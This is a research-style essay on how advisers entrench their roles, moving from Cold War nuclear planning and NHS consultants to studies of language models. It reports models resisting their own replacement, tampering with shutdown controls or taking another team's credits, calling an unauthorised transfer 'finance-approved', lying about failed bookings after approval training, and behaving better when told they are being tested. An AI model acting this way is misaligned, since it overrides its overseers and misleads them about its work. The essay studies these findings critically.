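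Outsiders had little access to the plan. The planners created a special category of secrecy for it, and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, got cooperation from Power's staff only because he carried a letter from the president giving him nearly the authority of the Secretary of Defense. He reported that the damage standards might be causing overkill and creating unjustified demands for more forces. He still recommended putting the plan into effect, as the best that anyone could expect in the circumstances. Eisenhower said that the plan frightened the devil out of him. According to Rosenberg, Eisenhower came to see that it might be "an engine generating escalating force requirements", but by then he had only weeks left in office.

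It was also hard to change only part of the plan. When General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out of an attack if China wasn't fighting, Power reportedly answered that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan". The planners had timed the bombers' routes and attacks to work together, and warned that leaving targets out would make the rest of the attack less effective. They may well have been right about their own plan, but, like the Kaiser in 1914, the leaders had no other plan of the same quality to compare it with.

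It is less clear how much the country depended on SAC's planners. According to the National Security Archive, McNamara was confident that he and the president could have improvised an attack without using any of the plan's options. If he was right, the country needed the planners less than they implied. But nobody tested his belief, and the Kaiser had been similarly confident.

McNamara had more success limiting the demand for weapons than changing the plan itself. The revised plan of 1962 gave the president five options, which a critic described as five choices for massive retaliation, and its basic structure lasted until the late 1970s. But McNamara's office took over the formal statement of how many weapons the country needed. The Joint Chiefs' requirements would have doubled the 1961 stockpile by the end of the decade, but McNamara got it to level off at about 32,500 without first winning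 the argument about targets.

### How much of the overkill was SAC's doing?

Eisenhower may have been less helpless than this suggests. In 1953 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs proposed a policy of graduated nuclear use, under which the United States would have struck enemy military forces first and held back unrestricted attacks. Eisenhower was content with the existing, looser wording. Rosenberg writes in his later paper for the Naval Historical Center that the lack of limits clearly reflected the president's views. Eisenhower believed that making nuclear war look more terrible would better deter the Soviet Union. He also knew that Democrats in Congress would attack any limit as weakness. The 1983 article, at least in Burr's summary, puts more weight on his failure to restrain the Air Force. Both accounts could be true, since Eisenhower might have wanted a frightening plan and still been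 appalled by the one he received.

The Air Force benefited, with its budget authority rising from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960 (Cato Institute, 2013). But this followed from the administration's choice to rely on nuclear weapons, because it hoped to avoid another war like Korea and the cost of matching the Soviet army. SAC didn't need to enlarge its own role to get that money.

There is strong evidence that SAC's advice had the effect of entrenching its role. The target list and the demand for weapons both grew beyond what several well-informed critics thought necessary, and SAC's planning role grew with them. Kent's account is direct evidence that the Air Force deliberately gave up one goal to secure control of the planning, but it doesn't show that SAC lengthened its target lists for that purpose.

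Ward and colleagues' definition of intention helps to separate the two. If SAC wanted a long list only to win control of planning, it should have lost interest in the list once it had control. From August 1960 SAC's commander ran the joint staff, yet the staff still planned for a higher chance of delivery than was required. SAC then objected to the revised plan of 1962 because the plan held some weapons in reserve. SAC therefore probably believed in the long list, or wanted the bombers and missiles that came with it. Belief alone could explain a great deal. When General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed centralised planning in 1959, he wrote that any error "should be on the safe side". An adviser that rounds up at every step for safety will recommend a large role for itself, even if it never thinks about its role.

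Of the precedents, this one most resembles the air-defence case. SAC's planners supplied many of the estimates by which leaders judged their plan, and technical choices that looked small had large effects on how much the state built. The biggest difference is that nobody ever carried out the plan, so the planners couldn't earn trust by winning, as the strategist does.

Another important difference was that rival services checked SAC's claims. In 1957 Army and Navy planners jointly critiqued SAC's requirements and showed that it was assigning more weapons than it needed to. The rivals weren't neutral. Much of the evidence against SAC comes from Burke's own papers, and the Navy proposed a smaller force that would survive a first strike and threaten mainly cities, which suited its own Polaris submarines. But the rivals had enough expertise to find the inflated numbers, and a reason to look for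 them. A state whose army, navy and air force all used the same strategist would get much less of this criticism.

SAC's influence also outlasted the people who built it. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) reports that the force SAC's successor command preferred in 1992 essentially became the country's nuclear posture. By then the Cold War had ended and the generals of 1960 had long since retired. The successor may have had this influence because it inherited an entrenched position, or simply because it knew more than anyone else about nuclear forces.

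### Consultants in English hospitals

The military cases are detailed but few, and historians chose them because something seemed to have gone wrong. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) instead covers roughly three quarters of England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run its general hospitals. Its data run from 2009/10 to 2012/13 and contain 495 observations, each of one trust in one year. The number of trusts fell from 128 to 120 over that period, mostly because some merged. On average, a trust spent about £1.2 million a year on consultants.

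A panel regression predicted each trust's spending on consultants from its spending the year before, controlling for size, activity, location and other features. The coefficient on the previous year's spending was between 0.52 and 0.59. So a trust that spent £1 million more than a similar trust in one year would, on average, spend about £520,000 to £590,000 more than that trust the next year.

Sturdy and colleagues call this "demand inflation" and describe a cycle that could cause it. Managers hire consultants to feel in control of an uncertain situation, the feeling fades after the consultants leave, and the managers hire them again. But because the coefficient is below 1, the predicted increase in spending shrinks each year. At 0.59, an extra £1 million this year predicts £590,000 more next year, about £350,000 the year after and about £200,000 the year after that. In Oberman's terms, a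 habit like this fades by about 40 percent a year unless something renews it. The English health service's total spending on consultants rose from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014, but the regression can't explain that rise.

The coefficient may reflect lasting differences in trusts' needs rather than a habit. Suppose one trust has old buildings and complicated contracts, and needs £2 million of outside advice every year, while another needs only £400,000. Last year's spending would predict this year's perfectly, although neither trust had formed a habit. The regression controls for some of these differences, but can't control for all of them. A consulting project that runs across two financial years would also link one year's spending to the next. Sturdy and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove causation.

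They also found that trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient and contracted out more services, such as cleaning and maintenance. Moving from low to high spending was associated with a 3.5 or 8 percent worsening in efficiency, depending on the measure. They found no significant evidence that inefficiency led trusts to hire more consultants.

The size of the efficiency loss is very uncertain, however. The University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* summarises an earlier study by the same group, covering the same years. That study put the average loss at only £10,600 per trust each year, excluding fees. An average trust has 734 beds and spends about £391,000 per bed, or roughly £290 million a year, and 3.5 percent of that is about £10 million. The larger figure compares heavy users with light ones and the smaller is an average over all trusts,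 but this can hardly explain a gap of nearly a thousandfold. And about a third of the trusts in the top quarter for consultancy spending became moderately more efficient.

In the University of Bristol's *Research finds NHS’ use of management consultants is a harmful habit*, Ian Kirkpatrick says that the biggest users of consultants were trusts with relatively more managers. This counts against the idea that trusts lose managers as they rely on outside advice, and then need more of it. Relying on consultants could still weaken a trust's ability to do the work itself, because the number of managers is little guide to their skills. A trust could employ many managers who commission and supervise consultants but few who could replace them.

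According to the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*, the link between managers and consultants was weaker in trusts that had more internal consultants, who do much the same work as the outside firms. This suggests that keeping officers on the payroll may do little to limit a state's reliance on an AI strategist if their job becomes running it. Officers who still draw up plans themselves might limit that reliance more. The finding is only a correlation in hospitals, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence on the question.

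The hospital studies provide weak evidence that consultants' advice is entrenching in effect. They measure how much trusts keep buying, which is close to reliance, but not what the trusts would lose if the consultants left. They provide even weaker evidence that the advice is entrenching in aim. Consulting firms have an obvious motive, since they often reward staff for repeat business, and earlier research cited by Sturdy and colleagues puts repeat business at 50 to 70 percent of firms' projects. But the data contain only total spending, not which firms a trust hired or what those firms recommended, so they can't show whether the advice led to the next contract.

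Clients may also want more advice for reasons of their own. Andrew Sturdy lists legitimising decisions among the things consultants do, because a recommendation carries more weight from an expensive outsider. A minister who had already decided on a risky operation might similarly want the AI strategist's approval to point to if the operation failed. The strategist's role would then grow even if its advice were unbiased.

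Consultants charge a fee for each new project, which a finance director can question, whereas an AI strategist on a fixed contract could take on twice as many decisions without changing the bill. Consultants also seem to have kept their clients without improving efficiency in most trusts. That makes them a poor model of an adviser whose plans work, but it suggests that clients may keep buying advice when they can't easily judge its results.

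### Speed and copying

All these human advisers worked slowly. Ten years passed between the Joint Chiefs' decision to give priority to Soviet nuclear forces and the creation of the joint staff in Omaha. Critics had time to write their objections, although they mostly lost. Even so, reviewers struggled to keep up. Eisenhower began looking into how large a nuclear force the country needed in the spring of 1958, and the resulting committee reported in February 1960. An AI strategist that revised its plans every week would have produced more than 90 versions in that time, and the report would have described an arrangement that no longer existed.

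Human staffs also consist of different people. Navy officers served on the joint staff while their own service criticised it, and some insiders later published diaries and memoirs. Copies of one strategist would probably share the same blind spots. If three independent reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of noticing a tilt in a plan, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 66 percent. If the reviewers are copies that always notice or miss the same things, the chance stays at 30 percent. It could be lower still if the strategist under review is another copy, because a reviewer with the same tilt may see nothing wrong with the plan.

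## Experiments on language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, change one detail, such as who would benefit from the answer, and see whether the advice changes. Historians can't rerun the 1950s to see what the Strategic Air Command would have advised if it had nothing to gain from a longer target list. The models in these experiments weren't superhuman and didn't advise governments, so the results show leanings that current training can leave in a model. A future AI strategist might have stronger leanings or none.

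### Advice that favours AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 100 requests for advice, asking for the five best options in investment, study, careers or startups. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, even though a question like "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" doesn't mention it. When AI appeared, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study or startups to found, but in only 41 percent of the investment lists.

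Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than "bias" because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list. AI may be an excellent subject to study. The wording of the questions probably contributed too, since every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and concurrent work they cite found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

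To measure bias, they needed questions with known answers, and US government wage records supplied some. The models overestimated the pay of AI jobs by 11.0 percent and that of closely matched other jobs by 3.5 percent. Trabelsi and colleagues then swapped the titles within matched pairs of jobs and left the occupation, location, industry and year alone. The AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent, while the AI jobs in those pairs really paid only 2.7 percent more. The models had picked up a real difference and exaggerated it. (The records contained too few titles that differed only in the word "AI", so the researchers had to swap whole titles, and some of the effect could come from other things a title suggests, such as seniority.)

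The models overestimated the number of degrees and certificates awarded by AI programmes by 28 percent relative to neighbouring computing programmes, so general enthusiasm for technology doesn't seem to explain the pattern. All 11 models erred in the same direction on both salaries and degrees.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest causes that don't involve a motive. Much of the text that models learn from associates AI with growth. Developers tell models that they are AI assistants, and preference training favours answers that sound helpful and ambitious. Models also increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which could reinforce any existing leaning. A strategist could acquire the same habit in the same way, and its advice would then deepen the state's dependence on it even if it had no interest in its own role.

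In the air-defence case, a strategist that overestimated its own plan C in this way by just 3 percent would rate it at 80.3 percent instead of 78, slightly above the human crews' 80. The models' extra error on AI salaries was more than twice as large, though nobody has tested whether they make the same error about AI-run air defences.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), six models saw the track records of a human expert and an algorithm and chose which should do a task. This is closer to the strategist's situation than *Pro-AI Bias*, which didn't have models choose between a person and a machine. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model leaned significantly toward the algorithm, and in three it leaned toward the human. Most of the models would apparently have delegated to the algorithm even when it had done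 worse. GPT-4 Turbo correctly picked whichever had done better, so this bias isn't inevitable. All six models are now old, and they had no stake in the choice because the algorithm wasn't a version of themselves.

### The maker's products and the model's own name

Some models favor their own maker as well as AI in general. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 20 scenarios where they wrote software that needed an outside service, such as data storage or messaging, and several companies offered comparable options. It compared ten models whose makers sell such services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three models that have no such connection. Six of the ten chose the affiliated company's services significantly more often than the unconnected models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and built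 a whole ten-file project, the difference reached 39.2 points.

These projects also show something like lock-in. Four of the ten files did jobs technically unrelated to the first file, so the model could have used any company's services for them. In the strongest case, when the first file used the affiliated company, 90.3 percent of the choices in those four files went to the same company. Catal and colleagues describe this as one choice cascading into later ones. But the figure covers only projects that began with the affiliated company, and a model that chose that company every time, regardless of its first choice, would score just as high. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to assign the first choice at random and check whether the later ones followed it.

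Some models' leaning toward their makers also shows in their opinions. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on the other companies. The experiment found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The difference was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned the others. Given a story that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, Grok 4.3 gave one of the most extreme answers, advising the user that no changes were needed in dealing with xAI.

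A reader couldn't have identified this bias from a single answer, because there can be good reasons to consider a particular scandal minor. Finke and Casper needed many stories and a comparison between companies to find it. They leave open whether developers intended it, caused it by accident, or didn't directly cause it.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) separates a model's preference for itself from the real merits of its maker's products. Some models can't identify themselves when called through an API, so the researchers could tell GPT-4o that it was either ChatGPT or Gemini. They then asked it to rate the safety of a chatbot that would help a hospital with treatment decisions. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a chatbot built on GPT 4.77 out of 7 and one built on Gemini 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. The products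 were the same, so the name given to the model must have changed its advice.

In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered a job candidate and a security product, the models significantly favoured the option associated with their assigned identity. Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point, but a model's ratings vary so little that the associated option still came out ahead about 66 percent of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased only reduced this to 65 percent.

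In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models estimated the likelihood of an AI bubble. Their reasoning often mentioned that working for Anthropic gave them a conflict of interest, but not whether this had biased the estimate, which a minister would want to know.

### Judging one's own replacement

In the test closest to self-entrenching advice, a model judges whether to replace a system like itself. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios for *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, each with benchmark scores for a deployed system and a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score was up to 5 percentage points higher. A model judged each scenario once as the deployed system and once as the candidate, with the same scores both times. A 1-point improvement may or may not justify the trouble of switching, but the model's answer shouldn't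 depend on which role it was given.

Thirteen of the 23 models tested changed their answer in a self-serving way in more than 40 percent of scenarios, recommending staying when they were the deployed system and switching when they were the candidate. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast. A model choosing at random would make this change in 25 percent of scenarios, but it would make the opposite, self-defeating change just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues almost never saw the self-defeating change.

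The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than about 2 points better, which is about the margin between plan C and plan A. Deployed models often cited integration risks or switching costs that weren't in the scenario, but dismissed the same costs when cast as the candidate. A real ministry does face switching costs, so it would find such an argument harder to reject.

Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios as an outsider with no stake. Models' answers as candidates generally agreed with their answers as outsiders, but the most biased models answered differently as deployed systems. This suggests that most of the bias comes from deployed systems resisting replacement. But the model whose results they plot in detail also tended to keep the old system as an outsider when the scores were close. So when options are nearly tied, some of the inconsistency may come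 from candidates overselling themselves.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. The table gives the rate of self-serving reversals for two versions of the same Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| What the instructions added | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
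| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |

The figures in the right-hand column are uncertain because repeated runs of the reasoning version with no added instructions varied by about 15 points. Only the drop to 3.2 percent is clearly larger than that. If the drop in the last row is real, it is rather worrying, since it would mean the reasoning model behaved better when it knew someone was testing it.

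When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and the models' real names, some models favoured their own product line. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude had the stronger profile. This resembles the strategist suggested by Bostrom's argument, which would accept a successor with the same goal but resist a rival. The resemblance may be superficial, because training data about product families could produce the same behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted nearly any replacement, including models with lower scores, so its excellent result on the main test may partly reflect deference. A strategist like that wouldn't entrench itself, but it might let a worse model take over a city's defence.

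The experiments can't rule out role-play, in which a model told that it is the deployed system argues for that system as a lawyer would for a client. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure doesn't reveal motives. But a ministry would also tell its strategist what it is and what job it has. If this is enough to bias the advice, the ministry has a problem whether or not the model is role-playing.

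### Taking resources and staying on

An AI that recommends its own continued use is behaving differently from one that breaks rules to stay in service. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the second kind of behaviour by giving ten models seven office-like tasks in a sandboxed computer system. In one task, the model must finish some analyses before the administrators shut down the machine it is working on. In another, it must cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget. Each task has an official route and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's credits without approval. The instructions never suggest the shortcut.

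Each task had eight variants, and every model tried each variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, but their true rates could still be about 2 percent.

Blocking the official route increased use of the forbidden shortcut by far the most. The models took it in 4 of 210 runs in the standard variant and in 37 of 210 when the official route couldn't work, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same problem, but reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

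Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they found no "direct evidence for coherent strategic planning against user interests". They use "instrumental convergence behaviour" to label a type of action and don't claim to know its cause. Their review of the logs supports this caution. In 74 of the 83 cases where the log clearly showed a shortcut aimed at the task, the model had tried the official route first. That looks more like persistence at the task than power-seeking, and most of the shortcuts had nothing to do with the model's own survival.

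Recommending plan C breaks no rule, so the 5.1 percent doesn't estimate how often a strategist would recommend it. Two variants in which the policy allowed the shortcut are more relevant. The differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report imply that the models took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in about one when it didn't. So even when the models were allowed to take extra resources, they mostly did so only when they had a reason. That is mildly reassuring about today's models, though a strategist would nearly always have a reason to want better data.

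Some models also misdescribed what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". A leader who relied on the strategist's own reports wouldn't notice if it expanded its role without permission and described the change as approved.

### Training on users' approval

None of these experiments trained the models, so they can't show how a leaning arises. An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), did train them, with approval as the reward, much as in Oberman's model. It repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models started out well behaved and learned to manipulate and deceive within a few rounds. For example, a booking assistant learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had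 failed, because users rated it badly if it admitted the error.

When only 2 percent of the users in a therapy-like setting would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed. If this carries over, an AI strategist trained on leaders' ratings might treat one susceptible minister differently from the rest of the cabinet, and an audit of the others' conversations would miss this.

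Removing the bad examples from training didn't always help. When a second model screened out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of travelling. The models' written reasoning wasn't a safeguard either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A strategist could similarly justify every extension of its role as good for the city, and an auditor might find no other explanation in its reasoning.

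This study is weaker evidence about Oberman's mechanism, in which an adviser gives up some approval now to gain more later. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, manipulation was rewarded within one or two exchanges. They tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant further increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. They also used simulated users and never rewarded a model for making anyone dependent on it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the pressure comes from competition for an audience, which more closely resembles rival vendors competing for a ministry's contract.

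### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had a model choose between nearly tied plans that would give it larger or smaller roles afterwards. The replacement test comes closest because its scores are close and it swaps the model's identity. But the model decides only whether it should stay, and an AI keeps the job either way. The studies of salaries and degrees measure a leaning toward AI in general, and *Instrumental Choices* measures rule-breaking. Tilting advice toward a larger role for the model would involve neither replacement nor rule-breaking.

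The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Suppose a city can put all its interceptors under one central cell or leave each battery to its own crew. The researchers supply the estimates, and both plans stop 79 percent of raids. In one version, the model being tested would run the cell. In the others, an equally capable AI from another vendor would run it, or a human staff would. Nothing else in the text changes, and the researchers shuffle the order and names of the plans. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

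| Who would run the central cell | How often the model recommends it |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 64% |
| Another vendor's AI | 60% |
| A human staff | 45% |

A model with no tilt toward AI or itself may not recommend the cell exactly half the time, since other considerations may lead it to favour or oppose centralisation. Those considerations apply equally to all three rows, so the differences between rows measure the tilt. Here the model leans 15 points toward AI over people and only 4 more toward itself. That would be a reason to keep a human staff as an option, and switching vendors wouldn't help much. A further version could name the same vendor's next model, to test whether the extra 4 points favour the model itself or its product line.

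Detecting a 15-point difference reliably would take about 170 answers per row, but a 4-point difference would take about 2,300. The answers should come from many different scenarios, because asking one question 2,300 times would mostly measure how the model responds to that question. The total is modest compared with the roughly 41,000 queries that Lehr and colleagues ran.

The researchers should also vary the gap between the plans to measure how much defence the model would give up for a larger role. If it recommended its own cell half the time even when the cell stopped 2 points fewer raids, but gave up nothing for a cell run by humans, its tilt would be 2 points, the same as the sacrifice in plan C.

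An honest model might still favour itself because it believes it would run the cell better than estimated. Experimenters could tell the model that the estimates already account for the ability of whoever runs the cell, but it might not believe this. They could therefore also ask it to estimate each plan's success from raw data, with the same three beneficiaries. If it gave its own cell 81 percent and an identically equipped rival 79, the bias would be in its estimates, and a leader who saw only the ranking would miss it.

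To test whether the model is aiming for a larger role, the researchers could guarantee it one whatever it recommends, as Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires. A fall from 64 percent to 60 in recommendations for the model's own cell would point to such an aim, while no change would suggest a habit of speaking well of anything with its name on it.

These single choices would not reveal effects that build up over a long relationship. In a longer experiment, the model would advise a simulated ministry on, say, 50 decisions, with a memory of earlier ones, and the researchers would periodically switch it off to measure how well the ministry coped without it. They would need to make the work look as ordinary as the tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, where only 11 of the 1,680 logs clearly showed a model suspecting a test. A superhuman strategist would probably be much better at recognising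 a test, and might keep its suspicion out of the log.

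## Reliance on AI advice as observed in use

Most experiments on advice are short and low-stakes. Dependence builds up over months, among people with real decisions to make, so evidence from ordinary use of AI systems also matters. Some of the most detailed evidence is about Claude, Anthropic's language model. It covers members of the public who talked to Claude on Anthropic's website, and the US military, which adopted Claude for intelligence work and then removed it in 2026.

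### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* analyses a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Anthropic's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant ones, such as those about coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

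The "reliance and dependency" scale measures how well someone seems to function without the AI. In a mild case, the person habitually checks with it or feels uneasy without it, but copes. In a moderate case, they have difficulty functioning without it and bring many of their problems to it. In a severe case, they can't function without it. The scale measures dependence more than reliance, despite its name.

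Other scales concern people who hand over their judgment. A user might ask Claude to rule on who is right and wrong in their life, or might have it make their decisions and write the messages that carry them out. Anthropic published approximate rates for each level:

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
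| Delegated value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 600 of the 1.5 million conversations showed severe dependence. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first, and some worried about reaching the message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

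The rates are per conversation and can't easily be turned into a share of people. Someone who depends heavily on Claude might open twenty conversations a day and mention the dependence in only one. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't watch reliance grow over time as it does in Oberman's model. A person who has never been without the AI has little reason to say they couldn't manage without it. Likewise, a general staff whose AI strategist had never failed would probably show few signs of dependence in its messages.

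The ratings are approximate. In a check on 50 conversations, the larger model gave the same rating as a human 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time.

A bigger problem for this report is that the scales omit some forms of dependence. They count handing technical tasks to the AI as no delegation, so a planner who had Claude write every supply schedule would score "none". The researchers also don't treat a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example is a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. A navy that expects its enemy to jam GPS would still need that skill. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about how dependent a military planning staff might become.

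Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for this kind of help, and that they gave up their judgment voluntarily while Claude obliged rather than pushing them in a particular direction. If that is right, they became dependent even though the adviser was not trying to make them so. But training on approval could favour a model that obliges, and a consistent bias in its advice would be almost impossible to detect by reading one conversation at a time.

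Two of the four researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, were at Anthropic, which supplied the conversations and the models that rated them. The company has a commercial interest in low rates. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, so they had little reason to understate the danger. The researchers published their prompts, so another AI company could repeat the study on its own users. Outsiders can't check the original results because the conversations are private.

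### What the ratings imply about approval

Oberman's model assumes that approval rises with reliance. *Who's in Charge?* drew its user ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they handed over their judgment to the AI, unless they seemed to regret acting on its advice.

This is modest support for Oberman's assumption. The comparison covers delegated judgment and distorted beliefs, but not the scale for reliance and dependency. It also compares different conversations, whereas the model assumes that the same person becomes more approving as their reliance grows. People who ask an AI to decide for them might just rate generously. Nobody knows how these users would have rated an answer that left the decision to them.

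One example, in which an overwhelmed user asks the AI to "just decide for me", suggests how training could pick up the preference anyway. The study's preference model gave a score of 0.84 to a reply that issued orders and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but left the choice with the user. But the researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, and the model had no strong leaning overall.

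Whether the drop in approval after regret protects a state from bad advice depends on how clearly the outcome reveals the mistake to its leaders. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message that Claude drafted may find out within the hour that it was a bad idea. A minister who adopts plan C in the air-defence case never sees how plan A would have done, and so has nothing to regret.

The minister is more like another group in the data, users who had come to believe something false with the AI's encouragement and seemed to have acted on it. They still rated those conversations above average, and most apparently never discovered the error. Leaders who accepted an inflated estimate for plan C would be in a similar position, and the strategist's developers could not detect the inflation from their approval.

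The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe signs of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the increase may also reflect changes in which conversations get rated. Different people may be leaving ratings, and as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer ratings will be complaints about such mistakes.

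### How the Pentagon came to remove Claude

No one tested what these users would lose if Claude were taken away. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came closer to running that test on itself.

According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. Much of its work went through Maven. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which summarises a BBC investigation, reports that analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped pick out possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. Claude did this kind of work during the war with Iran, as a planning aid rather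 than a strategist.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to take more control of its products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Fortune (2026) reports that he also promised to help with a smooth transition to another provider.

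On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, called the designation unprecedented. Cancelling the contract would have ended only the Pentagon's own purchases. The designation also stopped other military contractors from building Claude into their products, and Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) suggests it was arguably the department's best tool for stopping them.

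Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to a supplier whose policy preferences are "baked into the model", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. He also feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it failed the military, Fortune (2026) reported in March. Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. It later added that the appeals court majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so far that it could cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

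The courts split because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

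The ruling is relevant to AI strategists generally because someone will have trained each of them. A state that takes an AI's advice also has to trust the company that made it. In Weber's example, an occupying army similarly gained control of a country's officials by replacing the people at the top. But the Pentagon's complaint was nearly the opposite of self-entrenchment, since it worried that Claude would refuse work, while a self-entrenching strategist would try to take on more.

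### Just over seven months

Officials disagreed about how hard it would be to remove Claude. In February a senior official called disentangling it "an enormous pain in the ass", according to Fortune (2026). A week later, Hegseth allowed six months for it. Military Times quotes Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, as saying that certification could take 12 to 18 months when one system replaces another.

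Many users resisted the phase-out. Three weeks in, some were stalling and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One contractor said career IT staff hated the move because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The same contractor complained that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave different answers to the same query. Programmers missed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, although a senior official said they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

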